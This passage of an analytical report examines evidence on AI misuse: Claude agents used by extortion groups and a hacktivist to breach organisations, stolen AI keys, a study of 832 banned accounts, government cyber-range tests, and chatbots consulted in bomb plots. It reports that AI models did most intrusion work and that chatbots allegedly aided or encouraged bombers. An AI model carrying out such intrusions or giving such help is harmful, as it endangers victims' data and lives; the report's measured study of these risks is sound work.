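The second operation involved several people Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Anthropic gives no total number of victims. Some of the affiliates attacked software companies to reach their customers, so a single break-in could affect many organisations. One affiliate breached a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of digital access passes from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all of that work.

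In other intrusions, the affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, though they had an obvious reason to exaggerate during an extortion attempt.

The affiliates typically gave Claude a general goal, such as finding valuable data, and left it to work out the details. They often didn't understand the victim's systems themselves, but they still decided what to do with the results, including whom to extort and what to sell. Their methods were familiar and depended heavily on stolen passwords and access codes. AI reduced the effort needed to understand each new network, which matters most to criminals who attack whatever they happen to find.

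One French-speaking hacktivist, a person who hacks for political reasons, carried out the third operation. In spring 2026 this person targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14. The stolen material included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from children. The hacktivist took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management service, including records of people's political opinions.

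Claude helped the hacktivist write attack tools, coordinate other AI agents and build a search engine for the stolen data. The search engine combined this data with tens of millions of entries from older leaks. The hacktivist published the search engine on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides who runs a site, so that anyone could search by name for people associated with the targeted political movement. The hacktivist, not Claude, chose the victims and decided to expose them.

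Anthropic presents the case as evidence that AI can turn a minor hacktivist into a serious threat. One person got into 14 organisations and built a working search engine for their data, but Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled this person was beforehand. AI may have given a near-beginner new abilities, or it may have made an already competent programmer much more productive. The case fits both explanations equally well, and only the first would contradict what Hughes and colleagues found on the forums.

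Attacks in which AI acted more autonomously weren't always more harmful. Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins it reported. A criminal who closely guides an AI agent through one important company's network may do more damage than one who leaves agents to search thousands of unimportant networks.

### Attacks run on other people's AI accounts

The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a long code, similar to a password, that lets software use an AI model at the account holder's expense. People sometimes publish their keys by accident, for example in program code they share online, and criminals search for them.

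The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates found AI keys while robbing their victims. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, so the original victim was paying for the AI used in those attacks. Attackers can also resell a stolen key, and using one makes their activity look like the legitimate customer's.

In every ShinyHunters case where Anthropic traced stolen keys, the thieves had taken them from its customers, not from Anthropic's own systems. A Russian-speaking group that had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to gain access to an unreleased Claude model. Another group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly connected its customers to a different model, and stole their login details to sell to other criminals.

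Sandra Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, also told a US House of Representatives subcommittee about a criminal group that had claimed responsibility for tampering with popular shared software. She warned that the tampering could expose many organisations' AI keys (Joyce, 2026, *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*).

Stolen access makes account bans and verified access less effective, because the person a company checked may not be the person using the account. It also makes attackers harder to count, since one person can use many accounts, and an account that appears to belong to an attacker may belong to a victim.

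### The study of 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what AI misuse usually looks like, because companies tend to publish the most remarkable ones. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) takes a broader view, analysing 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All three authors wrote for Anthropic, and Klein is the investigator who spoke to CyberScoop.

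The 832 accounts were not a random sample. Anthropic banned more, but the study includes only those with enough recorded detail to match the users' activities to MITRE's catalogue. Someone who used Claude for weeks was probably more likely to qualify than someone who asked for one piece of malware and left. The study also leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch.

Most of the account holders used AI to prepare attacks or to avoid detection. The table lists some of the main uses, and an account can appear in more than one row.

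| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing attack tools and other capabilities | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Spreading inside a network | 6.5% |

The last row represents 54 accounts. This low share suggests that the operations in Anthropic's case reports, in which AI moved from one computer to another inside a victim's network, were unusual even among the misusers Anthropic had studied in detail. A small number of attackers can still do serious harm by robbing many organisations. The true share may also be higher if attackers who use AI this way are better at hiding.

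Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together ratings of what Anthropic knew about the attacker, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Because these parts are added rather than multiplied, an account can score highly even if one of them is missing. For example, a user who developed working malware could receive a substantial score even if Anthropic found no sign that they had attacked anyone with it. The scores therefore reflect how much each account worries Anthropic, not how much damage its user did.

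The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

In an invented example, Anthropic catches 300 low-risk accounts in each half of the year, along with 150 riskier accounts in the first half and 380 in the second. The riskier share then rises from 33% to 56%. If the real number of riskier users never changed, Anthropic must have become about two and a half times as good at catching them while getting no better at catching the others. That would be a large improvement in six months, so better detection is more likely to explain part of the rise than all of it. Some effect is plausible because Anthropic began developing a classifier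 for operations like the data-extortion case around August 2025, shortly before the second half of the study began.

The scoring could also exaggerate the change. Anthropic chose the weights and the boundary between low and medium risk. If many accounts were just below that boundary in the first half, a small rise in their scores would move a large share of them across it. The score also relies partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so a change in what they detect could affect the scores even if users behaved as before.

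Some of the study's findings partly result from its scoring method. The study reports that people who used AI to spread inside networks had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But Guru and colleagues give a high weight to spreading inside a network, which they treat as one of the most harmful activities, and this partly explains the higher average. The difference would be independent evidence of danger only if, for example, these people also turned out to have robbed more victims.

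Changes in what people asked for are better evidence that misuse became more serious. Between the two halves, the use of AI to find accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%, and its use to move stolen data out automatically rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing attack tools fell by 12%, and its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves, a number that would probably have risen if Anthropic had simply been seeing more of what each user did. But these shifts are modest compared with the jump from 33% to 56%, and the late stages of an attack remained a small part of the total throughout the year.

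On the most cautious reading, some attackers moved from using AI to prepare attacks to using it during them, and the risk scores make this change look larger than it was. Outsiders would need the underlying records to test this. Verizon, a telecommunications company, included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but the data came from Anthropic.

### How Google's and OpenAI's findings compare

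OpenAI has described a less dramatic change. In its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), attackers typically use AI alongside traditional tools, and most of the case studies concern romance scams, other frauds and covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's findings may differ from Anthropic's because the companies have different users, chose different kinds of cases to publish or reported at different times. By June 2026, Google was describing AI use closer to what Anthropic had seen.

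Joyce told Congress that the most important shift of the previous year was from typing requests into a chatbot to deploying agents. Google had observed a group with suspected links to China using agents against technology companies in Asia. The agents could study a target and choose their next tool on their own. The group used other AI software to find and test weaknesses. Google also saw a North Korean group send thousands of repetitive requests to an AI model to analyse ways of exploiting software flaws. Joyce said this produced a larger collection of attack tools than the group could practically have managed without AI.

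These findings support Anthropic's general claim that state-linked attackers have begun to use agents, but they provide no evidence about its estimate of 80 to 90%. Joyce also argued that attackers don't need the most advanced models, because good scaffolding can make a weaker model effective. The study of banned accounts supports this argument. The Chinese-linked group in the November 2025 case received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The scaffolding that joined those techniques together set the group apart.

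Google also found criminals who had used AI to discover a zero-day, a software flaw the maker doesn't know about, and to develop a way to exploit it. They planned to attack many victims at once, but Google told the maker, which fixed the flaw before they could. In June 2026, Joyce called this the only confirmed case Google had seen of an attacker developing such an exploit with AI, though she expected others were already in use.

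Three months later, Anthropic reported another possible case. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, at least two of them undergraduates, had targeted about 50 organisations and set AI agents to search for flaws in security products around the clock. One search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic learned from the hackers' use of Claude that they had confirmed some of their findings in their own test lab. The evidence for Google's case is stronger because the software's maker examined and fixed the flaw.

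## Is AI making large-scale cyberattacks more damaging?

AI has made serious cyberattacks faster and cheaper to attempt, but the figures available in December 2026 don't show whether attacks have become more damaging overall. People often conflate what a model can do in a test, what attackers do with it, and how much harm results. If an agent breaks into a test copy of the bicycle shop's website, the shop loses nothing until a thief uses that ability on the real site. The loss then depends on what the thief takes and how soon the owner notices.

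The evidence is strongest on AI's hacking ability, because government testers can measure it directly. AI companies and security companies see parts of real attacks. Hardly anyone can add up the losses from these attacks, let alone work out what share AI caused.

### How fast test results improved in 2026

AISI tests models with two main kinds of exercise. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a model has to find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The second kind, a cyber range, is more demanding because the model has to link dozens of steps across several computers and recover when a step fails.

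Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In the same round of tests it failed on Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial control system, though it got stuck among the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial equipment. A later version finished both ranges, as The Decoder reported. The run counts for that later version and for GPT-5.5 in the table come from Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

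| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one run that a technical fault cut short |
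| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is a hardened company network that AISI built without deliberately including a way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the two models' success as a rapid advance since April. Besides applying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

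GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The more widely quoted figures of about five hours and $50 describe GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks. A fair comparison would need human attackers working on the same network.

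The models were tested with their cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get them to do. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. Because of a setup error, the models started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold, though without any passwords. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. The result is good evidence that the models can work their way through a carefully built network, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside or avoid getting caught.

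Progress may have been slowest in avoiding detection. In separate tests of individual skills by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% at evasion, up from 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to attacks on fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but the tests used different targets. Irregular's hardest challenges involved real software and hardware, while AISI simulated the network of a company that followed good security practice, and such a network can still contain mistakes.

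AISI regards its results as a minimum, since a model that passes a test may be capable of more. The $168 is also a minimum, because it covers only the use of the model in a successful run. A criminal would also pay for attempts on targets that turn out to be too difficult or to have nothing worth stealing. Even so, the sum is small compared with the ransoms that criminals demand, and attackers who use a stolen API key don't pay it themselves.

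AISI also estimates how quickly models' "time horizons" are growing. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months.

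In a year, models would go from handling one-hour tasks to handling tasks of almost three hours if the horizon doubles every eight months, or almost six hours if it doubles every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted, and they solved so much of the test suite that AISI could measure their horizons only roughly.

The February estimate also capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. An attacker who lets these models run longer could probably get more from them than the trend implies.

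### More known flaws, and a steady share exploited

Attackers have not visibly matched what AI models can do in tests. The serious operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026 used models below its strongest tier, and people still chose the victims. Records of software flaws give a broader view because they also cover attackers who use no AI or whose AI use nobody has noticed.

By 13 November 2026, researchers had recorded 100,222 software vulnerabilities that year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the security company VulnCheck. Josh Bressers, a researcher at the company, attributes most of what it is seeing to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*). Microsoft fixed 1,474 flaws in its October updates and another 1,094 in November.

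The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Attackers still ignore the typical new flaw. But if the share is steady, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, because 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 750 flaws and 1.4% of 100,000 is about 1,400.

That doesn't mean harm has doubled, because one flaw in a widely used program can matter more than hundreds in obscure ones. The count also doesn't distinguish a flaw that one group used once from one that criminals used against thousands of companies. The percentage may be too low for 2026, since attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn and investigators have had even less time to notice the attacks.

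Most recorded flaws had been in the software for some time, and recording them gives the makers a chance to fix them, so not every recorded flaw is a new danger. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has not fallen as the total has risen, nor has it risen sharply. It should have fallen if AI were only finding trivial flaws, and risen sharply if AI had made it easy to turn any flaw into a working attack. However, the two effects could be partly cancelling each other out.

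### What breach figures can show

Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which drew on more than 31,000 security incidents, found that attackers most often got in by exploiting a software flaw. This was how 31% of breaches began, and it was the first time in the yearly study's 19 years that flaws had overtaken stolen passwords and other credentials (Verizon, 2026). Ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, according to Machine Herald's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study. TeckNexus' *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* adds that ransom payments were declining.

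These figures are a poor guide to the effect of current AI because of their dates. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview more than five months after that period ended.

The figures are also shares rather than totals. The share of breaches that begin with a software flaw can rise because attackers exploit more flaws or because fewer of them succeed with stolen passwords. Ransomware can appear in more breaches while criminals collect less money, if more victims keep good backups or refuse to pay. A hospital that refuses to pay still has to cancel appointments and rebuild its systems, so falling payments don't prove that the damage is falling. To answer the question, researchers would need yearly totals for ransoms and for the cost of disruption and recovery, and a way to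 tell which attacks would have failed without AI.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of failures hit US banks, airlines, technology companies and government agencies within a few days. Many people suspected an attack, and a Fortune headline described bank accounts and airline tickets as "under attack from rogue AI". Others blamed the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. The table summarises the causes affected organisations or officials gave in ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026).

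| Date | Organisation | What happened | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | All US flights grounded for hours | Work to replace old cables flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Online delays at several large banks | A "software bug" |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Some departures delayed | A "technology issue" unrelated to cybersecurity |
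| 17 November | Apple | Some services unavailable | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Customers had trouble signing in | A technical issue, with no sign of a cybersecurity cause |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | A classified network slowed down | Scheduled maintenance |

Microsoft's email service also faltered worldwide for most of a day.

No public evidence supports the claim of an attack. *FBI Finds No Cyberattacks Behind Widespread Tech Outages* (Williams, 2026) reported that the FBI found no sign of malicious activity. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate failures connected with maintenance and technical changes, not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. Officials and companies may prefer to play down an attack, but hiding one would have required several unrelated organisations to give false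 explanations in the same week.

The evidence for flawed patches (software fixes that cause new faults) is better but covers much less than many headlines implied. Only the NSA's trouble has a clear public link to security fixes. Clayton connected it to patching newly identified vulnerabilities, and Fox Business reported that these were in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI-assisted researchers had found the PHP flaws over the summer. The NSA itself described the trouble as scheduled maintenance, which is consistent with this because organisations often install fixes during maintenance.

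The other explanations don't establish the same cause. The FAA was replacing cables, not installing a security patch. JPMorgan Chase and United didn't mention a security patch, and Apple didn't say what its update was for. Fortune nevertheless headlined Lichtenberg's article with the claim that flawed patches "broke banks and airlines". *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that US Senator Mark Warner also blamed a rush to patch software.

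Hurried patching is a plausible cause of some of the failures. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of the company A Security, told Reuters that emergency fixes go into important systems within hours, often without full testing. But some of the clustering may be chance. Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, logged 6.4 million reports in the US in a week. Its research chief told Fortune that the cluster was "a bit of a coincidence" and that the trend was falling.

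Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that nobody had fully explained the outages. There may never be an independent explanation, because in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, the US government body that examined major incidents. Hanson (2026), in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*, found that this had largely left the affected organisations to investigate themselves.

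If patching did slow the NSA's network, AI contributed to the disruption without anyone misusing it. Researchers used AI to find flaws, and the repairs would then have caused the slowdown. This side effect of defence belongs in any account of how AI affects security, but it would be wrong to count it as damage from AI-assisted attacks.

### Why AI may favour attackers

An attacker needs only one way into a network, while a defender has to close all of them. Both can use AI to find flaws. The attacker can exploit a flaw immediately, but the defender has to confirm it, then write, test and install a fix without interrupting work.

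Organisations were already getting slower at the last of these steps before the 2026 surge. According to Hive Security's (2026) summary of Verizon's study, the median time to fully patch a vulnerability that attackers were known to exploit rose from 32 days to 43 in a year. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38%. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) also reports that organisations are fixing flaws more slowly while attackers are exploiting them faster. Tenable has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, but it also supplied data for the study.

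Faster attacks make little difference to organisations that were already exposed for weeks, but they remove much of the protection that others get from patching within a week or so. As an illustration with invented attack times, suppose attackers need seven days to build a working attack after a flaw becomes public, and AI cuts this to one day. An organisation that takes 43 days to install the fix goes from 36 days of exposure to 42, an increase of about a sixth. An organisation that takes eight days goes from one day of exposure to seven.

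Security agencies have taken this side of the argument seriously. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years". Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) called the warning unprecedented. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". These statements are expert judgements about what may happen and do not measure damage.

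### Why AI may favour defenders

Defenders also have advantages. A software company has the full code of its products, can test them openly for as long as it likes, and can sometimes fix a flaw for every customer with one update. An attacker who has spent weeks finding the same flaw can then no longer use it against anyone who has installed the update. Before the criminals could use the AI-developed exploit that Google discovered, an update fixed the flaw.

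Defenders can use AI for more than finding flaws before attackers do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, describes how AI can make systems harder to attack, detect and investigate intrusions, and automate the response. The last two could matter as much as finding flaws, because Zero Energy had nobody to notice an intruder and remove them. An AI system that monitors a network overnight might do some of this work for organisations that can't afford night staff. AISI and the NCSC expect defenders to keep an advantage only if organisations prepare.

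So far AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of vulnerabilities found with its models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, which means about 4% of the reported flaws had fixes.

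The true share may be higher, since maintainers may have fixed some flaws that the ledger doesn't yet show as fixed. Other maintainers may have received their reports only recently, and some flaws may be too minor to deserve quick attention. But delays in record-keeping can't easily explain such a wide gap. Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software, and they don't have more time to check reports when an AI system sends them hundreds. Arun Sundararajan, who studies technology and operations at New York University, told ABC News that detection had become "dramatically better" but correction had not improved as much.

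The backlog of unfixed flaws matters most if criminals get AI models that can find the same flaws before maintainers fix them. Until then, a flaw known only to its finder and the maintainer is no more dangerous than it was before it was found. AI that writes and tests reliable fixes would help, but someone still has to install them, and Verizon's study found that organisations were slow to patch even flaws they already had good reason to fix.

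The balance between attack and defence will probably differ from one organisation to another. A large cloud company with its own security staff can find flaws, fix them and update its systems centrally. A small hospital with old equipment depends on others for fixes and may be unable to switch a machine off to install them. AI could therefore make the cloud company safer and the hospital less safe. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if both sides have similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to areas where people still contribute, such as niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and help from insiders.

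### The sceptics' case

A sceptic can accept every test result from 2026 and still doubt that AI will cause a cyber catastrophe. Attackers exploit only about one in 70 recorded flaws, which suggests that a shortage of flaws isn't what limits them. If so, finding more won't increase harm proportionally. Criminals also need ways to turn stolen access into money without getting arrested, and Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of handing that work to AI agents. Governments have long had skilled hackers, and fear of retaliation probably does more than lack of ability to stop them from destroying another country's infrastructure.

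The sceptic can also point out that break-ins would cause a catastrophe only if many important systems failed together and stayed broken while their owners tried to restore them. When the FAA grounded every flight in the United States, it lifted the order within hours. Ransomware gangs have attacked organisations for years, and most of the economy has kept working. None of AISI's ranges measures how long a victim would take to recover.

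Tests have since shown that several narrower claims sceptics could reasonably make at the end of 2025 no longer hold. In April 2026, Mythos Preview carried out a whole cyberattack alone on a weakly defended simulated network, something Bengio and colleagues had judged AI unable to do. The two Astra models then found their own way through Zero Energy, which showed that models can do more than follow a route that testers have planted. Cooling Tower, the industrial range, went from unsolved to solved between two versions of the same model. Invented findings, such as the false passwords that slowed the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case, evidently didn't stop the newer models from succeeding repeatedly.

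The claims about damage have held up better, though not completely. If attackers lack skilled people rather than flaws to exploit, agents that do skilled work ease that shortage. At the FAA, a single piece of cable work was enough to stop every departure in the country. The FAA recovered quickly, but its engineers knew what work was under way and nobody was trying to stop them from repairing the network. An attacker might slow the recovery by destroying backups or striking again.

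The largest gap in the evidence is how well AI models perform against active defence. AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response to attacks. It also plans to run the next version of Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. Those tests should show how much the setup error and the lack of defenders contributed to the two Astra models' results.

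## What part has AI played in real bombings and bomb plots?

Several people accused of building or planning bombs consulted AI chatbots first, but no public case establishes that a bombing succeeded because of AI. In the two American bombings with the fullest public record, the attacker also had military training or a human supplier. Most of this evidence comes from police and prosecutors rather than AI companies. Investigators can read a suspect's questions on a seized laptop, but they seldom publish the chatbot's answers, and they don't have to determine how well the suspect would have done without them.

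### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven people nearby had minor injuries. Six days later the local sheriff, Kevin McMahill, announced that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he asked about explosives, where to make some of his purchases, and how to buy a phone without identifying himself. Fortune (2025) reports that he also asked about ammunition and what Arizona law allowed people to buy.

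McMahill called the use of AI a "game changer". He said it was the first U.S. case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build such a device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activity.

Both statements may be accurate, since McMahill was describing what was new about the case and OpenAI was describing the content of the answers. But a chatbot can save an attacker time by collecting public information, so ChatGPT may still have made a difference even if OpenAI's description is right. OpenAI also had an interest in playing down ChatGPT's role, and the press accounts list Livelsberger's questions but not the answers he received.

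Livelsberger would probably have carried out the attack anyway. He was a Green Beret (a member of the Army's Special Forces) who had deployed twice. Not every Green Beret is an explosives specialist, but he had far more relevant training than most civilians, and he could have used a search engine to answer most of the questions that police described. ChatGPT may have saved him a few hours, but even that is uncertain. When McMahill spoke, investigators had not established what set off the explosion and still had to recover data from a laptop, a phone and a watch.

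Livelsberger's ChatGPT records may have helped the police more than the chatbot's answers helped him. He had no criminal history, and neither the FBI nor the local police knew of him before the explosion. Afterwards, his questions to ChatGPT and a journal on his phone let investigators reconstruct much of his planning.

### The Palm Springs clinic bombing

On 17 May 2025 a car bomb exploded outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. It killed Guy Bartkus, the 25-year-old who had brought it there, and injured four other people. The evidence about AI comes from an FBI investigator's affidavit in the case against a second man, whom prosecutors accused of supplying Bartkus with a large quantity of an explosives precursor.

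According to the affidavit, records from an AI chat program showed that Bartkus had researched explosives in January 2025, a few days before the alleged supplier came to stay with him for about two weeks. During the visit, the two men reportedly ran experiments in Bartkus's garage. The alleged supplier died in custody in June 2025, so these claims were never tested at trial.

Bartkus would have found the supplier harder to replace than the chat program. If the program had refused to answer, he could have looked elsewhere during the four months before the bombing, or asked his visitor. Without the supplier, he would have had to obtain the material himself, and a seller might have noticed and reported him. Controls on chemical sales let shops and governments intervene at that point.

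The chat program's answers may still have saved Bartkus from mistakes or made him confident enough to go on. The affidavit describes what he researched but doesn't establish what he learned from it, and investigators could not ask him because he died in the explosion.

Both American bombings took place in the first half of 2025, when chatbots were much weaker than they are in December 2026. A person with the same intentions might now get more useful answers or meet stricter safeguards, so the two cases are poor evidence of how much current models would help.

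### Three cases with unproven allegations

In a British case from November 2026, a chatbot allegedly encouraged the defendant. A 38-year-old supermarket manager from Essex, a "prepper" who was preparing for the collapse of society, went on trial charged with possessing explosives with intent to endanger life or cause serious damage. Police had raided his flat on 10 March and found a homemade explosive device, which an army bomb disposal team had to disarm. The raid led to the evacuation of 80 properties, according to Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026).

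According to Columbia Gorge News, the court heard that he called ChatGPT "Prometheus" and discussed his fears about the state of the world with it. ChatGPT's replies allegedly encouraged him to prepare for a disaster and included the words "you have the right mind set".

Encouragement affects how many people try to build a bomb, while technical help mainly affects how many succeed. A worried friend might have talked the man out of it, but he might also have found people who agreed with him on prepper forums, which existed long before ChatGPT. The main differences between a chatbot and a forum are that a chatbot is private and available at any hour, and a few quoted words aren't enough to tell whether that mattered.

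At a trial like this one, a prosecutor might use the same conversations to show that the defendant was serious, while a defence lawyer might use them to show that he feared a disaster and had no wish to attack anyone. A report that a court "has heard" something therefore doesn't mean that the court has found it to be true.

NBC News' *Helped by AI, man built bombs he planned to detonate in Manhattan* (2025) reports a more direct claim of technical help. American prosecutors allege that a 55-year-old man from Long Island, New York, built seven bombs with the help of AI, and that he called the process "easier than buying gun powder".

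If he said this, it is a rare example of an accused bomber comparing his method with an alternative. But he compared making something with buying it, not using AI with using a search engine or a manual. The remark may show only that he found the work easy. It would be evidence of uplift if he had already tried and failed to follow a written guide.

A third allegation comes from India's National Investigation Agency, in a 7,500-page charge sheet on a car bombing that killed 11 people near the Red Fort in Delhi. According to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), the agency claims that one of the accused used ChatGPT to research explosive weapons. He was allegedly the "in-house engineer" of an offshoot of al-Qaeda, and had obtained components for devices and tested them in a forest. The article describes his research as being about a different kind of weapon from the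 car bomb. It doesn't say that ChatGPT explained how to build the car bomb, though its title might suggest that.

If the charge sheet is right, ChatGPT was one of several resources available to someone who already had a technical role in an organised group. The group would probably have continued without it, perhaps more slowly.

### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*. The paper, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova, analyses twelve violent plots in which the plotters had used AI chatbots. It covers Europe and North America, where the institute had identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI since the beginning of 2025.

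Renard and colleagues examine whether AI has played a part in preparing violence. They note that many militants and sympathisers already use AI to make or spread propaganda, but they exclude that use. They also compare what the plotters did with what experts had warned terrorists might do. The comparison is useful because much earlier writing concerned ambitious possibilities such as biological weapons and attacks with autonomous vehicles.

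Despite the title, the twelve cases are violent plots in general, not specifically bomb plots. The analysis opens with a teenager in Montreal, whom police arrested in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that he used AI "in the potential planning of an attack" but did not disclose how. A chatbot can play a part in a plot, such as by helping someone choose a date or write a manifesto, without helping to build anything.

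The total also depends on what counts as terrorism. The FBI concluded that the Las Vegas explosion was probably a suicide, and that post-traumatic stress disorder, family problems and personal grievances may have contributed to it. Another researcher might still count it as terrorism because it involved a bomb and a prominent hotel. The Essex prepper's case is also hard to classify, because the court has to decide whether he meant to harm anyone. The collection contains only twelve cases, so including or excluding two of them changes the total by a sixth.

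Renard and colleagues' collection of plots supports the claim that some plotters in these regions now consult chatbots while preparing violence. This is more modest than their own claim that AI is "quickly becoming a key feature in terrorist activities". They chose the plots because the plotters had used AI, so there is no comparison group of plots without it. The collection can therefore show what plotters use AI for, but not whether AI has made plots more common or more successful.

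ICCT's stated aim was to describe how AI already facilitates terrorism and how this might develop, not to measure uplift. A small collection of cases is well suited to describing current use. If several plotters in different countries ask for the same kind of help, developers learn which requests to watch for, even if nobody knows how much the answers helped.

Officials have been similarly cautious about saying that AI has helped attackers succeed. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in October 2026 that terrorists had tried to use AI to "improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies", according to LADbible's *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat* (2026). McCallum has access to secret intelligence, and his statement is evidence that terrorists are interested in AI, but it doesn't show that AI has improved their attacks.

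### What former members of Boko Haram describe

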